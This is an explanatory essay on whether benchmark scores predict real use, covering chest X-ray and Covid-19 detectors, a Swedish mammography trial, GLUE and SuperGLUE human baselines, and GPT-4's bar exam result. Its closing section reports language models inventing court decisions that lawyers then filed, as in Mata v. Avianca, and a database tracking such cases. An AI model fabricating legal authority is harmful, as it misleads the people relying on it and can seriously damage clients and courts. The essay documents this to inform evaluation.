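A change of hospital alone can make a model less accurate at reading chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the models on new images from the same places and on images from elsewhere, including a hospital network in Indiana.

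They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | New images, same source | The other of the two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
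| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of these five drops were statistically significant. The other two were the drops in Indiana for the networks trained at a single hospital. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so a moderate drop there would have been hard to detect.

Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, which looks like the worst failure in the table, comes from an inflated starting score. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each hospital's images separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana was therefore about as good as its scores at the hospitals it had trained on. It scored 0.931 only when the test mixed the two hospitals' images.

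The mixture helped because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scores 0.861 on the mixed test. Geirhos and colleagues used this pneumonia detector as an example of a shortcut.

A network can easily learn which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do only that, and it identified more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. Technicians' metal markers in the corners of the images helped, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network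 built for a single hospital can learn to use the department as a clue to pneumonia.

To test whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixed test and 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone choosing by the mixed test would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana, although the small number of Indiana cases makes the size of that reversal uncertain. ImageNet scores usually predicted which model would do better on new photographs, but the mixed test failed to do so here because a network could raise its score by exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates.

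### Covid-19 detectors

In 2020 many researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest images. Images of the new disease were scarce, so teams often took the Covid-19 cases from one collection and the non-Covid cases from another. This is an extreme form of the imbalance in Zech's training set, because a network can classify every image correctly just by recognising which collection it came from.

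DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models were almost perfect on unseen images from the same collections they were trained on, but their AUC fell to roughly 0.7 on images from other hospitals. The team found that lettering and markers outside the lungs had influenced the predictions.

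Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They found 2,212 papers from roughly the first ten months of 2020, of which 62 passed screening for relevance and quality. They judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Some teams had compared adults with Covid-19 to children with ordinary pneumonia, so a network could have scored well by telling adults from children. The reviewers assessed how teams had built and tested their models, so we can't tell from their finding how far accuracy would have dropped in a hospital.

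Accuracy can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a Covid-19 detector on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The first ended in February 2021 and the second continued until January 2022. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

### Breast screening in Sweden

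In mammography, one program's good results on stored images carried over to patients. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues found that Transpara, a commercial program that looks for breast cancer, was about as accurate on past mammograms as the average of 101 radiologists. A Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), then used a later version in routine screening.

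The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to standard screening and half to screening with the software. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026), the software gave each mammogram in the other group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

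A 2025 analysis by the trial team found that screening with the software detected 29% more cancers. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, reports this alongside the trial's first results, from 2023, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better test is whether screening misses fewer of the cancers that grow fast enough to cause harm.

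For this reason the final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was about 80% with the software and 73.8% with standard reading.

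Headlines reported a 12% cut in interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it did. The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence that the software helped.

The Swedish programme gave the software a much smaller job than the Thai clinics did. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a low risk score alone could not clear a woman. The software's risk score determined whether a second radiologist would also read the mammogram, and the software highlighted suspicious findings in higher-risk ones. In Thailand, a rejected photograph could send a patient to another clinic. The Swedish trial also screened a comparison group in the usual way at the same time, so it could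 measure whether the whole procedure worked better. Neither the Thai accuracy study nor any test on stored images could do that. But because the trial measured radiologists and software working together, it can't be used to forecast how well the software would do without them.

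## GLUE, SuperGLUE and the understanding of language

Each medical program did one task, and its benchmark tested that task on stored images. Researchers and companies drew a much broader inference from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks of English made up of short exercises with fixed answers. They treated a model's average score as a measure of how well it understands language in general. By January 2021 models had scored above the human baseline on both benchmarks, while other tests showed models of the same kind failing on very simple sentences.

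### Nine tasks and one average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing sets of English exercises into one benchmark. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a line from a film review is positive. Three are about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other four are forms of natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it.

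In one item from RTE, an inference task in both benchmarks, the premise is that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Reeve did have a famous accident, but the premise doesn't mention it, so the right answer is that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

The GLUE score is the plain average of nine task scores, and a task with two measures contributes the average of the two. Most tasks use accuracy, but the grammar and similarity tasks use correlations, so a GLUE score of 87 doesn't mean that a model got 87% of the items right. The average also gives a task with 146 test items the same weight as one with 391,000.

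Teams normally fine-tuned their models on each task before the test. The training sets ranged from 634 examples to 393,000.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference items on negation, quantifiers and similar features of language, which doesn't count towards the average. They said they did not expect scores on it to reflect performance in applications, because there is no natural source of inference items to draw a typical sample from.

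### GLUE's human baseline

GLUE had no overall human score for its first year, until Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired online workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and had five workers label each of up to 500 test items, taking the majority answer as the human one. People scored 87.1, and the best model in late May 2019 scored 83.9. By early July another model, XLNet, had reached 88.4.

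Nangia and Bowman had good reason to call their estimate of human performance conservative. On the grammar task, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On the task of identifying duplicate questions from the website Quora, the models beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. The models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and the researchers struggled to write instructions that matched Quora's labels, so the models' advantage probably came more from familiarity with Quora's labelling habits than from a better grasp of the questions. When BERT was limited to 500 training examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

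On items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This suggests that unclear items had lowered the human score. But the method itself causes some of the change, since dropping items that people disagree about also drops many that the majority gets wrong.

When models passed the human baseline for GLUE's average score, the best model score on its diagnostic set was still only 0.42, compared with an average of 0.80 for six language researchers. On this scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

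### SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021

Models had little room left to improve on GLUE, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and tested the suitable ones on people and BERT. They dropped tasks that people couldn't do without long training and tasks that BERT already did well. The eight remaining tasks counted equally toward the average score, as in GLUE.

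| Task | What the model does | BERT, 2019 | DeBERTa, January 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 79.0 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judges whether a text supports a claim mentioned in it | 87.6 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 73.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Marks each suggested answer about a paragraph true or false | 47.1 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
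| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news story | 71.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Judges whether one text follows from another | 79.0 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 69.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Works out whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | | **71.5** | **90.3** | **89.8** |

The BERT column shows a version with extra training on related data. SuperGLUE's makers expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close, especially on COPA and WSC, where people had scored 100. But about five months later, Google's T5 scored 88.9, closing 17 points of the 18-point gap, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

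Gaining the last point took more than a year. Microsoft's paper *DeBERTa* (2020) dates the first score above the human baseline to 29 December 2020, when a single DeBERTa model reached 89.9. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that Google's T5 + Meena system scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021. A combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3 a day later.

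Microsoft announced that DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". It planned to build DeBERTa into the language models behind Bing, Office and its customer-support tools. The same announcement said that the model was by no means at a human level of language understanding, because people can learn a new task from few examples or none. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which many policymakers read, explained that models had passed people on average but not on every task. Both publications were more careful than the phrase "surpasses human performance" suggests, but that phrase appeared in the headlines, including Microsoft's own.

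In the table, DeBERTa scored higher than people on three tasks and lower on five. Its narrow overall lead depended on MultiRC, where it was ahead by 9.1 points. Without that task, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3.

Some critics objected to how SuperGLUE averages its scores. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates them with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results more heavily, and puts people ahead of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6. That result seems to depend on including SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, because a geometric mean of the eight scored tasks still puts DeBERTa ahead, by 89.9 to 89.1.

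### Answers from half the question

By the time DeBERTa passed the baseline, researchers had known for nearly three years that models could do fairly well on some of these tasks without reading the whole question. The problem came from how people wrote the items. MultiNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, and SNLI are large collections of inference items. Workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise they were shown: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither.

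Workers who write thousands of sentences fall into habits. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so a word like "nobody" in a hypothesis is a strong hint that the answer is "contradiction". Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts.

For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it had no way to determine whether the hypothesis followed from it. It was still right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two halves of the MultiNLI test, where guessing would be right about a third of the time.

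The shortcut worked on many datasets but not all. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a check by Poliak and colleagues in which, on six of ten inference datasets, models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. GLUE's makers ran the same kind of check on their diagnostic set, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance. They had written those items by editing sentences slightly and labelling each pair in both directions, so the hypothesis alone gives little clue to the label.

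Artifacts of this kind can't explain the whole score. The best models of 2020 got about 91% on MultiNLI, far above the 54% that a simple classifier got from the hypothesis alone. These models must have compared the two sentences, though perhaps crudely.

Having a language model write the items doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses, without the premises, and tested it the same way on items written by people and by GPT-4. BERT got 72% right on the human-written items and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain much the same wording patterns as the workers', but more strongly.

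A model can also answer test questions correctly without understanding them if they overlap with its training questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* cites a study of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that is in neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE. The model BART correctly answered 76% of the test questions that also appeared in the training data, but under 2% of those where neither the question nor its answer did.

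### Tests that make shortcuts fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models relied on three rules of thumb that crudely compare each item's two sentences. For *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they wrote a test called HANS with many items on which those rules give the wrong answer.

The simplest of the three is word overlap, a rule that answers "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. For the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge in the corridor" and the hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge", that answer is right. The rule also gives "follows" for the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer", but there it is wrong. On a test made up of pairs like the first, a model that uses the rule will do as well as one that understands who thanked whom.

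Under the second rule, any unbroken run of words from the premise follows from it, so "The judge near the lawyer slept" would imply that the lawyer slept. Under the third, any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows from it, so "If the lawyer slept, the judge left" would also imply that the lawyer slept.

McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that BERT scored at or below chance on adversarial tests of this kind. A model that was guessing would get about half of the yes/no items right, so one that scores below chance must be following a wrong rule fairly consistently.

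HANS shows which rule a model follows, but it can't forecast how often the model will be wrong on ordinary text. Few people write pairs of sentences with the lawyer and the judge swapped. The error rate would depend on how often such pairs come up, which HANS was not designed to measure.

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie and colleagues had people write hypotheses to fool a model. They built a test from the ones that worked, trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. They then trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the resulting data.

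| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole item (%) | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |

In the last two rounds, seeing the premise raised accuracy by only about one point. The same model got 86% on MultiNLI without having trained on it.

These low scores partly reflect how the team chose the items. The writers in the second and third rounds were trying to fool versions of RoBERTa itself, so it was bound to do badly on them. Bowman later warned that a test made of one model's mistakes exaggerates that model's weakness. The results show that people could easily find inference items that RoBERTa got wrong, but 43% is no better than MultiNLI's 86% as a forecast of its accuracy on ordinary sentences.

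In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method of testing language models the way programmers test software. The tester picks one ability, such as handling negation, and writes a sentence template, which a tool fills with many different words. Some tests have a known answer, so a model should label "The food is not good" as negative. Others require only that the answer stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the city named in a complaint about an airline. A third kind checks the direction of any change, so adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the model's rating more positive.

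Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList, a method for finding failures in language models, and found serious ones in commercial programs for judging sentiment and in models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. In a small experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. A team about to release a product would want to know about these bugs. But a benchmark score measures average performance, so a model can score well and still have many bugs.

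### How good was the human baseline?

The tests described so far cast doubt on the models' scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 paper by Tedeschi and 11 colleagues, also questions the human scores. At the time, humans ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard.

One complaint is that human and model scores often come from different sets of questions. On BoolQ, for example, models answered 3,245 questions, while the human score came from only 100 of them. That small sample gives the human score of 89.0 a sampling error of about six points either way, so DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 points on that task could be due to chance.

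Pay also varied widely. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on most of the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers tested themselves, $17 on RTE and $3.60 on ReCoRD. The pay on MultiRC is unknown. DeBERTa had its largest leads on ReCoRD and MultiRC. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to careless work, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the tasks at higher pay. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* offers another explanation, that the scoring rules for ReCoRD and MultiRC may favour machine-made answers.

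The answer keys also contain errors. For a MultiRC question about what causes a change in an object's motion, the key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. For another, about an art collector's age at death, it lists "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" as wrong, though the passage gives his age as 81. A careful reader loses marks on such questions, while a model trained on similar ones may have picked up the patterns behind the labels. Errors in MultiRC matter more than errors in other tasks because MultiRC is the task that put DeBERTa ahead of people overall.

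For WiC, the task about word senses, Tedeschi and colleagues gave six items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. Most of them disagreed with the answer key on three of the six. In the key, for example, "line" has the same sense in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", but 14 of the 25 people disagreed. Several of the six items also appear in the paper's list of problem items, so the experiment can't show how much of WiC is faulty. It does show that a human score of 80 on this task may be due more to disagreement about word senses than to misreading.

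The setup also helped people in one way, because on most tasks the human score came from a majority vote of several workers, and a vote of five usually does better than any one of them. A typical person working alone would probably have scored lower than 89.8. DeBERTa's 90.3 also came from combining models, but a single DeBERTa model had already scored 89.9.

In the 2020 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman describes another problem. When reasonable people disagree about an item, the answer key usually records the most common answer. A model that has seen thousands of labelled examples may predict that answer better than any individual could. It would then get a superhuman score for predicting majority opinion, which is a real skill but not the one that "language understanding" suggests.

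Tedeschi and colleagues reject the claims of superhuman performance, but they say they can't claim that people were still better either, because nobody had run a fair comparison. Their criticisms cast little doubt on the progress from one model to the next. BERT scored 71.5 and DeBERTa 90.3 on the same items with the same faulty answer keys, and a 19-point difference is far too large to come from the problems with the human baseline.

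### A fine-tuned model and a general one

Microsoft's caveat about DeBERTa was that people can do a new task with little or no training on it. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) describes a way to test DeBERTa under those conditions, by giving it a task in words with at most a few examples instead of fine-tuning it. DeBERTa's SuperGLUE average was then between 65 and 70, more than 20 points below its fine-tuned score.

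That result lets us compare DeBERTa with ChatGPT. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* collects ChatGPT's early scores from other studies. All scores in the table are accuracies.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, no examples | ChatGPT, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| CB | 98.9 | 97.6 | 66.1 | 89.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | 78.9 | 58.0 |
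| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 64.3 | 85.2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 50.5 | 64.6 |

ChatGPT did worse than the fine-tuned DeBERTa on all five tasks, and Tedeschi and colleagues set it aside as still far from human level. But it could draft a letter, summarise a report and answer follow-up questions about either, while a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for COPA can only pick one of two causes. SuperGLUE rank was therefore a bad forecast of which system would be more useful as a general assistant, and someone who chose an assistant by SuperGLUE score in early 2023 would have picked the wrong one.

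The forecast looks better when neither model has trained on the task. ChatGPT then leads on four of the five tasks, by 6 to 23 points. Its COPA score is close to guessing, which may be due as much to the testers' wording of the question as to the model. The leaderboard ranking therefore depended heavily on fine-tuning. The fine-tuned scores were the relevant ones for a company with one narrow task and thousands of labelled examples, but the scores without examples were a better guide for almost everyone else.

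The SuperGLUE paper predicted that big gains on the benchmark would require new methods, including ways of learning from fewer examples. T5 and DeBERTa instead made those gains mostly by being larger and training on more text, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa still relied on the training examples for each task.

### Which tasks were close to real work

How well a score forecasts performance in practical use also depends on how closely the benchmark task resembles that use. BoolQ's questions came from people typing into Google Search, and the model answers them from a Wikipedia passage. A search engine that shows a short answer above its results does a similar job, and some errors are tolerable there because the user can read the passage. Progress on BoolQ was therefore a reasonable forecast of progress on these short answers. GLUE's Quora task was even closer to a practical use, since a question-and-answer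 website can use a program that finds duplicate questions.

Most of the other tasks have no such counterpart. Nobody pays for a program that decides whether "board" has the same sense in two sentences. Understanding word senses is part of many useful jobs, but the other parts may be harder. A customer-service agent has to work out what the customer wants, ask when the request is unclear, find the account, follow the company's rules and carry out the right action. On the benchmarks, a model read a sentence or a passage and chose from a short list of answers. In the terms used for GSM8K, the benchmarks differed from the job in both the output and the way of judging success.

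The scores may also have understated how well models handle ordinary language. WSC uses pronouns that are deliberately hard to resolve, and most pronouns in conversation are much easier. A model that gets 90% of WSC right might get 99% of everyday pronouns right. Such an underestimate is quite likely for pronouns but less likely for inference. BERT failed on HANS pairs that are simpler than typical MultiNLI items, so difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for these models.

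### Whether the gap closed

Bowman made the main reply to the research on failures in his 2021 paper on underclaiming, where he complained that researchers keep citing the failures of outdated models. He argued that this is harmful even when meant to correct hype, because researchers who understate what models can do lose credibility when they warn about present harms and leave people less prepared for what later models may do.

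HANS is open to the same objection, because its best-known result is about BERT, a model from 2018. In his 2020 talk, Bowman cited work showing that the large version of BERT relied on such rules of thumb much less than the small one. But he didn't think the problem was solved. He said the newest models outperformed non-experts on nearly all the established tests but still failed often, sometimes in bizarre ways.

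In one example from the diagnostic set, "I ate pizza with olives" implies "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply "I ate some friends". Judging by word overlap would give the same answer for both. T5 scored about ten points below people on that set when its SuperGLUE average was within a point of theirs.

The diagnostic set's makers kept it in SuperGLUE, with the possible answers reduced to two, so it can be used to follow this gap. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored about 77 and the stronger BERT baseline of 2019 scored 38. By 2023, Google's PaLM had reached 72.9. The gap between models and people shrank from 39 points to about 4 in roughly four years on the same test. GLUE scores in 2019 gave much too high a forecast for these harder sentences, but it would also have been wrong to forecast that models would stay bad at them.

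We would learn less from running HANS or Adversarial NLI on a 2026 model than we did in 2019, because both tests have been public for years and their items are probably in the training data. A better check is to write new questions and vary them, as CheckList does. Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark of easy questions, does this too, and even the leading systems are still somewhat inconsistent under its stricter scoring. But most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so misunderstood sentences can account for only a minority.

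## The bar exam and legal work

Few people outside the field knew what a high score meant on GLUE or SuperGLUE, which researchers built to test machines. A bar exam is much more familiar, because most American states use one to decide who may practise law. When OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam in March 2023, many people took the result as a forecast of how well it would do a lawyer's work.

### How GPT-4 took the exam

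Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts worth a total of 400 points. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave all three parts to GPT-4 and to an early version of ChatGPT.

| Part | What candidates do | Hours | Points | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | Answer 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 | 200 | 157 | 116 |
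| Multistate Essay Exam | Write essays on six legal problems | 3 | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Multistate Performance Test | Write two documents, such as memos, from supplied facts and law | 3 | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **400** | **297** | **213** |

GPT-4's total score would pass in every state that uses the exam, while ChatGPT's would fail in all of them. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with an average of about 68% for people. It beat the human average in five of the seven subjects. It scored highest in contracts (88.1%) and lowest in civil procedure (61.1%), which people also find hardest.

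The team gave GPT-4 the essay questions from July 2022, one sub-question at a time. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded its answers against good ones that state bars had published. Their grades averaged 4.2 out of 6, and most states treat 4 as a pass. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions and didn't find them.

The performance test is the closest of the three parts to a lawyer's job. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal materials, often from an imaginary state, and must work only from those. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle because it might bring in real law that didn't apply, but it mostly kept to the supplied material.

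In late 2022, Katz and Bommarito found that GPT-3.5 got at best 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right. They also forecast from the trend, expecting a model to pass that part of the exam within 18 months. GPT-4 did so by March 2023. The forecast was right, but it concerned the same exam rather than a new task.

The result came with forecasts about legal work. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Pablo Arredondo, another of the researchers, told reporters that the model heralded "a new age in the practice of law", according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). He had co-founded Casetext, which had recently launched a legal assistant built on GPT-4.

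Arredondo, one of the researchers, said in an interview a month later (Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, 2023) that GPT-4 alone wasn't good enough for professional use and needed a lawyer's oversight. Katz and colleagues also warned that it might invent sources or misread facts, and recommended keeping a person involved in any legal use.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI advertised GPT-4's bar exam score as around the top 10% of test takers. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI never explained how it calculated its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure fits an unofficial conversion chart based on the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

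February is an unusual month to compare with because most people first take the exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score on the charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile among several other groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
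|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

All four rows describe the same GPT-4 score, which OpenAI reported as 298. The bottom row is the relevant one for comparing the model with lawyers, since almost all lawyers have passed the exam.

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. Official figures put the first-timers' mean at 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match it, so he used 287.6 as the mean for the whole exam. He then worked out the standard deviation σ from New York's pass mark x and the share of first-timers who fail:

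σ = (x − 287.6) / z,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share below it. His results imply a σ of about 34 points. On that curve, about 30 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100. Without the 30 who failed, it outscored 32 of the remaining 70, or about 45%. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group and his results give the 45th, but his method leads to the 45th.

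The essay grades are less certain than the multiple-choice score. In a real exam, trained graders use a detailed marking guide and don't know whose work they are reading. Martínez points out that the two researchers had no such guide, reported no training in bar grading, and knew which answers came from the model. However, they showed some samples to other lawyers without naming the source, and those lawyers gave the same grades or higher. The real exam also scales written scores to the multiple-choice results, while GPT-4's 84 and 56 points appear to be just 4.2/6 of the points available.

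If GPT-4's written score were nine points too high, its corrected score on that half would be below the 5th percentile among people who passed. It would still pass the exam, because its total was 28 points above the passing score in most states. So the claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer than any claim about how many lawyers it outscored.

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, he got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. But the wording of the instructions mattered. GPT-4 got 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer each question, and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings. Among people who passed, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

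### What a score can tell a law firm

Even if OpenAI's percentile had been right, a law firm couldn't have learned from it whether GPT-4 could research a point of law, because candidates answer from memory or from a library that the examiners provide.

Martínez doubts that the exam is a good measure even of human lawyers. It tests general principles rather than any particular state's law, and clients don't bring lawyers multiple-choice questions. Lawyers also have no professional reason to score above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it does on a test that universities use to rank applicants. He bases these arguments on the exam's content and doesn't compare lawyers' scores with their later work, as a test of predictive validity would require.

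The bar exam probably predicts performance in legal work less well for models than for people. A human candidate has usually spent seven years in higher education, including law school, and has learned to look up cases. Examiners don't need to check whether candidates make up court decisions, because people who know enough law to pass very rarely do. A model can know enough law to pass without having these habits.

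### Invented cases

Lawyers soon ran into this problem. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in Manhattan federal court, two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned them in June 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes made-up decisions as the best-known kind of AI mistake in law.

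The brief in *Mata* came from ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, which had failed the exam. The lawyers filed it on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. People often mention the case alongside GPT-4's exam result, but it doesn't show that a model can pass the exam and still invent cases. Later court cases are better evidence, because by then most of the popular models were at least as capable as GPT-4.

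The exam result couldn't have revealed the problem. In some of the multiple-choice runs, the researchers asked GPT-4 to cite legal authority for its answers, but the score depended only on which option it chose, so an imaginary citation didn't lower it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

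The number of new cases is falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. About 944 cases date from before 2026, according to the quarterly figures, but the database had only 690 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found a couple of hundred older cases since then. He may find more from recent months too. But use of AI in law has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If overall use has grown at a similar pace, the rate of invented citations has fallen faster than the number of cases.

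Nobody knows that rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. The database also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right that they are a small share of filings, but even one can seriously harm the client.

### Research tools and students with AI

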